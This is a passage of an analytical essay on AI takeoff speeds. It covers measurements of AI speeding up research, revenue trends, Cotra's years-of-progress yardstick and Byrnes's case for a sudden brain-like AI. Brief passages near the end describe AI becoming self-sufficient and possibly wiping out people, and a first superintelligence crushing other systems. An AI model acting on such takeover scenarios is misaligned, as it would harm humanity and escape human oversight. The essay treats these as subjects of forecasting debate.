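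Cotra also pointed out that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Christiano's 2021 series of doubling times, 12, 6 and 3 months, gives the same result, since all the doublings after the first fit into another twelve months. If r were 2, those later doublings would take about 29 months, and METR's measurement provides little evidence about r.

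### Tasks that agents finish alone

In *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its own agents completed research tasks without any human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were finishing the longer tasks more often than they had finished the shorter ones in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

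This is the kind of climb Christiano expected, in which AI does a job badly before it does it well. But a smooth rise in the success rate can produce a much less smooth rise in the speed of research. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, trying the agent first only cuts the average time from 3 hours to 2.8. At 46% the average is 2.1 hours, which makes work 1.4 times as fast. At 80% work would be 2.7 times as fast. Someone who looked only at the pace of research might think AI had suddenly become useful, when its success rate had been rising all along.

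Counting code overstates how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't make research eight times as fast, because when code is easier to produce, people also try ideas they wouldn't have bothered with before, and these are usually worse. But if engineers spent half their time coding and the other half couldn't be shortened, even instantaneous coding would only let them finish twice as much of everything, including code, so an eightfold rise means that they have changed how they work. Thomas Kwa of METR thought it plausible that researchers were getting more than twice as much done, though some colleagues disagreed.

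Most of these measures favour work that a computer can check. METR had previously found that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every four months. On 20 November it published a broader set of tests with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

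That failure matters because designing evaluations is ordinary work for an AI researcher. One would also expect it from reinforcement learning, since nobody can quickly confirm that a new research direction was a good choice.

### A test of research judgment

Very fast takeoffs in the AI Futures Model mostly require AI's research taste to improve quickly enough for each gain to speed up the next. Until recently, that rate of improvement had to be inferred from other fields. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

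They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test plans the experiments and interprets the results. Only a separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, can write and run the experiment code, which keeps coding skill out of the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on a single Nvidia H100 chip and at most five days in total.

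Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt served as the baseline. A model's score is the baseline's computing time divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. If the best expert needed 40 hours on the chip and the model needed 20, the model scores 2, as though it had the expert's judgment and a chip twice as fast.

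The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and have doubled every three months since.

The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model's final result relative to the expert's, ignoring how much computation the model used, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends may differ because progress on a problem slows during an attempt. A model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert could then have passed the expert's final result many hours earlier, so a small gain in quality becomes a large saving in computation. The faster trend is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, which depends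 on savings in computation, but it probably exaggerates how much the models' ideas have improved.

Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that progress sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index is enough to double research effort. The recent trend on TasteVal is close to that threshold, with the saving in computation doubling every 4.6 points since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before. The interval for the recent figure is 3.1 to 8.8, so it could be on either side of the threshold, and experimental judgment is only one part of research effort. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

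They call this a naive extrapolation, and the caution seems right. Their problems have clean scores that usually take under ten minutes to compute, and research on leading models rarely has such scores. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tried did only about half as well, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The test also gives each model its problem, so it can't measure skill at choosing problems.

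Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI judge how original 540 of the models' submissions were. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this is weak evidence that current AI can't invent anything. Of the human submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% altered one. Trying to invent something is probably a bad strategy for anyone with 40 hours on one chip.

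One of their smaller experiments is relevant to Erdil and Barnett's argument that a shortage of chips will hold back automated researchers. Making Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient with computation but raised the cost by 53%. That suggests thinking can partly replace experiments, but the interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

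### From partial to full automation

These results fit the continuous view of the period before full automation. AI passed through intermediate levels of ability, and it already speeds up research while well short of replacing researchers. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that companies wouldn't get far with automating research before a dangerous system appeared. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

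The evidence through late 2026 can't show whether the acceleration would continue after full automation. Research is getting faster partly because AI is taking over more of the tasks, and that source of speedup ends once AI does all of them. After that, the outcome depends on r. Research speed could have doubled in 2026 whether r is 0.7 or 1.4, but after full automation, software progress would slow down if r is 0.7 and speed up if it is 1.4.

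The measurements also come from a period when training computation was growing, although METR ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That judgement is about companies that keep buying chips, so Erdil and Barnett could accept it without changing their view of a software-only explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed.

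### Revenue

Christiano also predicted, in 2023, that on the slow-takeoff view general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before explosive growth, when output doubles every year. On the fast-takeoff view, he thought they could earn anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year before that point.

He used this range, which spans six factors of ten, to treat revenue as evidence. He supposed that, on the fast view, takeoff is equally likely to begin in any of the six. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six are ruled out. That outcome had a probability of two thirds on the fast view and was nearly certain on the slow view, so it favours the slow view by three to two. If revenue reaches $100 billion without a takeoff, four of the six are ruled out, and the evidence favours the slow view by three to one.

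Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to need a different kind of algorithm from today's language models, rejected the exercise. He argued that his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about the earnings of software he didn't consider close to AGI, just as one can't predict the half-life of tritium from the conservation of energy. He also thought it had always been obvious that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry.

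Christiano answered that any view about takeoff speed implies a view about earlier AI. If ordinary AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, takeoff is slow. Byrnes therefore had to expect ordinary AI to level off before that point, and Christiano asked why it could earn $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion.

Christiano seems right about the logic, and Byrnes seems right about the strength of the evidence so far. Most people on either side would have expected AI to earn a few billion dollars. Revenue in the trillions would be much harder to reconcile with a fast takeoff, but AI is still far from earning that much.

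Revenue has nevertheless grown faster than Christiano forecast. He guessed about $1 billion for 2023, rising to $10 billion in two or three years. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Starting from Christiano's $1 billion guess for 2023, those rates give about $15 billion for 2025 and, if the early 2026 pace lasted all year, about $120 billion for 2026. These figures are rough but should be about the right size. Revenue would then reach $10 trillion in a little over two more years at eightfold annual growth, or a little over three at fourfold.

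Part of that acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company with $10 billion of revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and one with $1 billion grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Whether total revenue keeps accelerating depends on whether Anthropic can go on growing tenfold at a much larger size.

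Christiano thought spending on AI might be a better measure than revenue, because companies may themselves use much of what their AI produces. Claude's help with Anthropic's research, for example, brings in no revenue directly, so revenue understates Claude's value.

Even so, AI revenue is tiny compared with the world economy. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so revenue of $120 billion would be about 0.1% of it.

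One of Christiano's marks for the start of the rapid transition was AI raising world output by about 10%. AI is still far below that mark unless it adds about a hundred times as much to output as the leading companies earn from it.

### Whether takeoff has begun

In 2024, people were already arguing about the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effect. In a LessWrong discussion that year, one commenter offered to bet at two-to-one odds against Christiano's forecast that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Companies were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value, and the commenter expected the gap to widen once AI automated research. The commenter was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been, but said the fast-takeoff camp had only ever expected a jump when AI could do AI research by itself.

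Another participant couldn't imagine a magical threshold between AI doing 99.99% of someone's work and doing all of it, which is Christiano's old argument about the last step of automation. The commenter accepted that automation was a matter of degree, but still expected growth to become much faster before the world economy had doubled, probably when people were no longer involved in the process.

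In a 2025 exchange, one commenter argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't started, because AI had had no discernible effect on world output, and so there had been little chance to see whether it would be slow. Someone else replied that takeoff had begun, but in a form that earlier models left out. In this view, AI was already better than most people at some things and was making programmers and mathematicians more productive, without being AGI.

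The sceptical commenter answered that Christiano had expected slightly weaker AI to transform the world before very powerful AI arrived. The world clearly hadn't been transformed, so if takeoff had begun or was only a few years away, it was the kind Christiano would call fast. The commenter didn't think takeoff had begun or was that close.

The strength of this argument depends on when world output first doubles within a single year. If that happens in 2029, a slow takeoff would require output to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. Output grew by about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, so it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028, which hardly anyone expects. If the one-year doubling comes in 2031, growth of 3%, 10%, 25% and 45% in the four years before it would be just enough for a slow takeoff, but growth of 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% would raise output by only 43%.

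Explosive growth before 2030 would therefore almost certainly be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly. If explosive growth comes in the late 2030s, his forecast could still be right. In 2022 he gave only about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030, so his forecast never required much economic change by 2026. The argument counts most against people who accept his picture of gradual economic change but now expect AI research to be fully automated within two or three years.

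## How the two camps state their disagreement now

By 2026 a person could expect AGI within five years and still think that life in 2050 would look much as it does today. Cotra wrote about this combination early that year in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A decade earlier, she recalled, people debating the dangers of AI had mostly disagreed about whether AGI was over a century away or might come in 20 years. Now even many people who doubt the dangers expect it within ten years, but the two groups still disagree about how much risk there is and what to do about it.

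Cotra thinks the dispute between people who fear AI and people who don't is "secretly still mostly about timelines". This is a different dispute from the one between the continuous and discontinuity views, and she uses "timelines" to mean more than forecasts of AGI. She suspects that many of the unworried expect AGI very early but expect AI to transform the physical world very late.

Two people might both expect AGI in 2030, while one expects an unrecognizable world by 2033 and the other by 2080. Their timelines are the same in the usual sense but 47 years apart in Cotra's. The date of transformation is the date of AGI plus the length of takeoff, so any disagreement about speed can be restated as a disagreement about a date. That makes her claim hard to dispute, but for the same reason it can't show whether the two older camps have stopped disagreeing about speed.

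### Years of progress per year

Unlike Bostrom, Cotra avoids measuring takeoff from AGI to superintelligence, because people use both words loosely. In January 2026 she had objected in Planned Obsolescence to the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She thinks people with the earliest dates for AGI tend to mean something weaker by it, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Two people may expect exactly the same events, including superintelligence in 2032, but forecast takeoffs of different lengths. One who dates AGI to late 2025 is forecasting a takeoff of more than six years, while one who reserves the term for AI that can do every cognitive task, and expects that in 2030, is forecasting two years.

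Cotra's yardstick is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology (computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robots and spacecraft) over the last 20 years or so. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year.

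In her version of the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves. The AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

In her slow view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but this starts only once AI and robots have automated the physical side of the industry as well. The change is more gradual, and people see some of it in the physical world before AI can do all of science. The world still becomes unrecognizable within a few years of that point. This is close to what 80,000 Hours expects from the chip and robot loops.

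Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and that they think automated science might go modestly faster than human science or only keep up the old pace when progress would otherwise have stalled.

The yardstick also converts a lead in AI into a lead in technology. The paces below are only illustrations of the three views.

| Years of progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead is worth | Time to make a century of progress |
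|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (no takeoff) | 9 months | 67 years |
| 25 (slow) | 12.5 years | 4 years |
| 400 (fast) | 200 years | 3 months |

Cotra thinks this number explains many other disagreements. A country six months ahead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead made its weapons two centuries more advanced, but not if it made them nine months more advanced. She would welcome a slowdown that gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200, which would still be 50 to 100 years of progress a year.

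She told 80,000 Hours there was a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world would look as different from today's as today's does from that of hunter-gatherers. She called this 10,000 years of progress, compared with the 25 years of progress that most people expect. These 10,000 years aren't the same unit as the years in her yardstick, because people invented very little during most of them. At the pace of the last two decades, the same change would take far less than 10,000 years.

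The yardstick shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. Cotra notes that on the fast view, a graph of AI's abilities would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while her graph of physical technology stays nearly flat and then shoots up. The same forecast can look continuous inside a company and like a jump everywhere else. But someone who expected AI's abilities to jump as well would draw nearly the same line for physical technology, so the yardstick doesn't distinguish the continuous view from the discontinuity view.

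The sceptics' best reason for expecting a low number is that the outside world limits the pace. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, put this idea forward in *AI as Normal Technology* and later discussed it with Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* The developers of a self-driving car, for example, have to test it on real roads to find the failures it needs to learn from. They have to wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this speed limit and the claim that worries about safety could delay the use of advanced AI for decades.

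The speed limit argument seems to apply better to cars than to AI research, since a company can test a new training algorithm on its own chips without involving the public. It is therefore stronger against a high number on Cotra's yardstick than against a software explosion, because a new battery, for example, still has to work outside the computer, however quickly AI designs it.

### A new kind of AI

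Cotra's fast and slow views both start from the point where AI can do all of science. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, doesn't expect today's kind of AI to get that far. He defends much of Yudkowsky's old "foom" scenario, including the idea of a small group building superintelligence with few chips in a world much like today's. He guesses that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks language models will never reach it, and that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will.

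Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its wrinkled outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and says the design of the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome. Humans with that one brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. So Byrnes thinks a fairly simple and extremely general way of learning exists, and that nobody has found it yet.

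Byrnes also disagrees about how AI would spread to new kinds of work, such as robotics. Economists expect people to develop the robotics algorithms, and people who expect language models to become AGI think AI will develop them. Byrnes thinks no separate algorithms will be needed, because the AI will already be a good robotics algorithm. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and he expects the new AI to learn the same way.

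It would also need very little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run an AI as capable and fast as a person. He estimates that training would take roughly 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. That is about a fiftieth of the figure Eth and Davidson used for a human upbringing, and far below Davidson's 2023 median of 10³⁶ for AGI with 2020 algorithms. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

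Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks impressive and on the way to AGI, superintelligence will be perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He puts the calendar time at two years at most. At the low end, a single training run could produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence in the same week.

Byrnes thinks so because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, which gave them much of what people know but makes it unclear how they would go far beyond it. The new kind would have to work things out for itself, more like AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch. Byrnes mentions children who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text wouldn't do that. He reasons that any obstacle that could keep the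 new kind from superintelligence would already have kept it from doing impressive work. He also expects people to ignore it until it can do things that language models can't, and language models can already do a lot.

The weaker versions might go unused. Training would be so cheap that developers wouldn't need early revenue to pay for chips, and their engineers would do better to improve the AI than to prepare a product. Byrnes isn't even sure the developers would use the weaker versions much themselves. This directly answers Christiano's claim that someone could have profited from a smaller version six months earlier, but it holds only if every team that gets close passes up the money.

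### Self-improvement as an optional extra

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff even if AI doesn't improve itself, and he thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on self-improvement. He argues that by the time the new AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too. It might then improve itself further, which would shorten an already short takeoff.

Byrnes explains the difference with Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of progress is effort divided by difficulty. *AI 2027* assumes that improvements get much harder to find but that automated researchers multiply the effort even faster. Byrnes assumes that the difficulty is low, so ordinary effort is enough. An effort of 1,000 against a difficulty of 100 gives the same speed as an effort of 10 against a difficulty of 1.

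He reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years of research to cross the gap that he thinks needs 30 at most. The forecast's own figure is about 118 years of work by one company's human researchers, or hundreds of thousands of person-years if the company has a few thousand of them. Either way, the estimates of research effort differ by a factor of thousands, but the calendar time is about the same.

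That difference determines how much the estimates of r matter. Someone who expects takeoff to come from automated research has to consider diminishing returns and experiments delayed by a shortage of chips. If 30 person-years are enough, takeoff will be sharp even if r is well below 1 and chips are scarce. In a note he added in July 2026, Byrnes argued that the long run of small improvements behind language models is partly a myth. To the extent that it is real, he thinks it comes from language models' reliance on data and computation, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

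### Would a weaker version come first?

Byrnes expects the objection that if a far better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it already. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies that could have come years earlier are rare. His examples include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that the proof might be elegant in hindsight and still take a very long time to find.

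Those examples show only that people can overlook a discovery for a long time. Byrnes puts more weight on the cortex, which he takes as proof that researchers are still missing important insights about learning. He expects language models to help find those insights only as tools, the way Google does, and not as researchers.

The most detailed comment on his post applies Christiano's 2018 argument to the new kind of AI. The commenter argues that people will have a crude version before they have a good one, and that they will run it on the largest clusters they have. They will probably also combine it with language models and imitation of human text, which would make it part of existing trends. The commenter expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of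 AI research.

The commenter used AlphaZero to estimate how long AI might take to pass through the human range. A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5. Each tenfold increase in computation seemed to add two to four standard deviations, so getting from the first level to the second would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. In practice, the commenter expected a smaller gain near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which would raise the requirement to about 40,000 times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the first estimate implies a year and a half to two and a half years, and the second more than four and a half.

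That would take years only if developers started with about as much computing power as they could get. If a working version fitted on ten chips, its developers could rent 3,000 the following week and have 300 times as much. So the reply depends on the first version being so inefficient that it needs a huge cluster. The commenter expects this, and suggests that early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. Nobody has built one, so that figure is a guess, as is Byrnes's estimate of a gaming card.

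Byrnes answered that he had claimed there would be little work between doing things language models can't do and superintelligence, not between nothing and superintelligence, so a crude version that performs no better than a language model doesn't count against him. He also doubted that imitation would help, because a person who hears a colleague say something baffling will ask what it means, and a habit of repeating it instead would get in the way of learning.

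Another reader argued that evolution can only build a brain out of small changes that are each useful, so the brain's method should be useful piece by piece rather than all or nothing. Someone else replied that this needn't hold for people who copy the finished design. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but if you take a modern one apart and rebuild it, it may do nothing until you add the last piece.

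The steam engine example is a good reply to the argument from evolution. It shows that progress can jump when people copy something that already works, but not that AI researchers will copy the brain piece by piece. Most of them don't work that way now, and combining half-understood ideas from neuroscience with language models would lead to smoother progress.

In the same discussion, Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. The commenter thought this comparison undermined Byrnes's picture, because the earlier programs weren't far below strong human players. By analogy, language models would already be doing a substantial share of human work when the new kind of AI arrived, and the world would be much better prepared than Byrnes describes.

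### What "timing" can mean

Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has complained that "fast" and "slow" takeoff, and takeoff speeds in general, are very unclear concepts. "Timing" is also unclear. Someone who says that only timing still divides the camps could mean that they disagree about when AI will be able to do all AI research, whether AI will transform the world before or after that date, or how long physical change will take after it. The last two rows of the table show the views of Byrnes and of Cotra's sceptics.

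| View | When AI can do all AI research | Has AI transformed the world by then? | When physical technology takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy changes first | 2040s, for many who hold it | Largely | Already under way |
| Software changes first | Late 2020s or early 2030s | No, but AI research is much faster | Within a few years |
| A new kind of AI | Roughly 2030 to 2050 | No | Soon after superintelligence, which takes 0 to 2 years |
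| No takeoff | Possibly soon | No | Not within decades, if ever |

Expected dates differ more within each camp than between the camps. Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect smooth progress, but Erdil's median date for automating remote work is in the mid-2040s, while Kokotajlo expects an automated coder in 2028. Byrnes expects the sharpest takeoff of the three, but his dates are later than Kokotajlo's. He says that the next kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, counting from 2025, and that nobody knows.

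Whether the world changes before or after full automation is much closer to the original dispute. It was already being confused with the question of dates in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), where Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a slow takeoff means AI has a large impact sooner. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect that impact later in calendar time, even if they expect it earlier relative to superintelligence.

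Many people with a continuous view now disagree with Christiano about how much the economy will change before AI research is automated. In *AI 2027*, as in Byrnes's account, the economy looks fairly normal until then. Byrnes expects nothing like Christiano's four-year doubling of world output. Christiano's original forecast is closer to the view of Erdil and Barnett, who expect AI to take over ordinary jobs on a large scale first.

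People also disagree about how soon physical change would follow. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects growth in physical production to start later than the intelligence explosion and run more slowly, because physical tasks are more varied than virtual ones, data on them is expensive to collect, and they involve real-world frictions. Forethought also thinks robot technology improves more slowly than AI. The efficiency of algorithms doubles every year or less, and computation per dollar on AI chips doubles about every two years, while Forethought guesses that robots take one to four years to improve twofold. At the fast end of that range, robots could keep up with algorithms that double once a year, so the expected delay depends a good deal on this guess.

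Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for the end of this process. AI would reach it if a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people, by running its own factories, mines, chip plants and robots. She thought this plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated it with her in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen.

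Byrnes expects that AI could survive without people almost as soon as AGI exists. He thinks it could wipe people out after very little preparation and then rebuild an economy, since there would already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. That number depends on his low estimate of the computation each one needs. With Erdil's brain-based estimate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 could have run about four million human-level AIs.

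### How much of the dispute is about timing

The strongest argument that the camps now disagree only about timing is that both expect a short transition in which AI at some point speeds up its own development. Lifland's median estimate for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence is two years. Byrnes allows zero to two years once the new kind of AI becomes relevant, and the commenter who argued with him expected six months to a few years. These estimates overlap too much to tell the camps apart by how long they expect takeoff to last.

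One remaining difference is how short the transition could be. Byrnes can imagine all of it happening within a week, which the delays in the AI Futures Project's models make almost impossible. He also starts counting later, when the new kind of AI first does something impressive. Lifland starts counting when AI replaces a company's coders, by which time people would have had years of experience with very capable systems of the same kind.

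The two camps would want quite different precautions even if they agreed that takeoff would begin in 2032 and last exactly a year. If hundreds of thousands of person-years of research have to happen in that year, only a company with an enormous number of chips can do it. Governments can find its data centres, and people inside the company can watch each model before they build the next. If 30 person-years are enough, Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch once the method was known. Tracking data centres would then help only slightly, and work on making the new AI safe would have to be done before anyone thought it important.

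People with a continuous view can reply that a smoother path gives the world time to adjust. Christiano hoped that AI systems with good aims would already have taken the opportunities that a hostile newcomer could use to grow explosively. Byrnes thinks this would require steps in capability far smaller than is plausible. Even if mediocre AGI had been working everywhere for five years, he expects the first superintelligence after it to outbid or crush all of it. They disagree about how much advantage one step can give, and they would still disagree if the steps were years apart.

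The camps may not have to disagree about whether language models lead to superintelligence. The commenter said that the case for a smoother takeoff didn't depend on this, because early versions of any new method would be weak and expensive. Byrnes predicts a sharp takeoff only from the point where the new method works, and he admits that he could be wrong about language models. He thought that question would be answered quite soon. Evidence from 2026 has gone against him on one part of the question, since AI is now speeding up research at Anthropic by more than one would expect of an ordinary software tool. But his test was whether AI could carry out a large project alone, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, and AI hasn't done that.

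Both camps could also turn out to be right, one after the other. Language models might automate AI research smoothly, as Davidson and Kokotajlo expect, and the automated researchers might then discover the method Byrnes has in mind. Byrnes doubts this, but he isn't sure he cares, because he worries about the world after the discovery. If 300,000 automated researchers could divide 30 person-years of work perfectly, they would finish it in under an hour. They couldn't, and training would still take the couple of weeks Byrnes expects, but the discovery would cause a sudden jump in a process that had been smooth until then.
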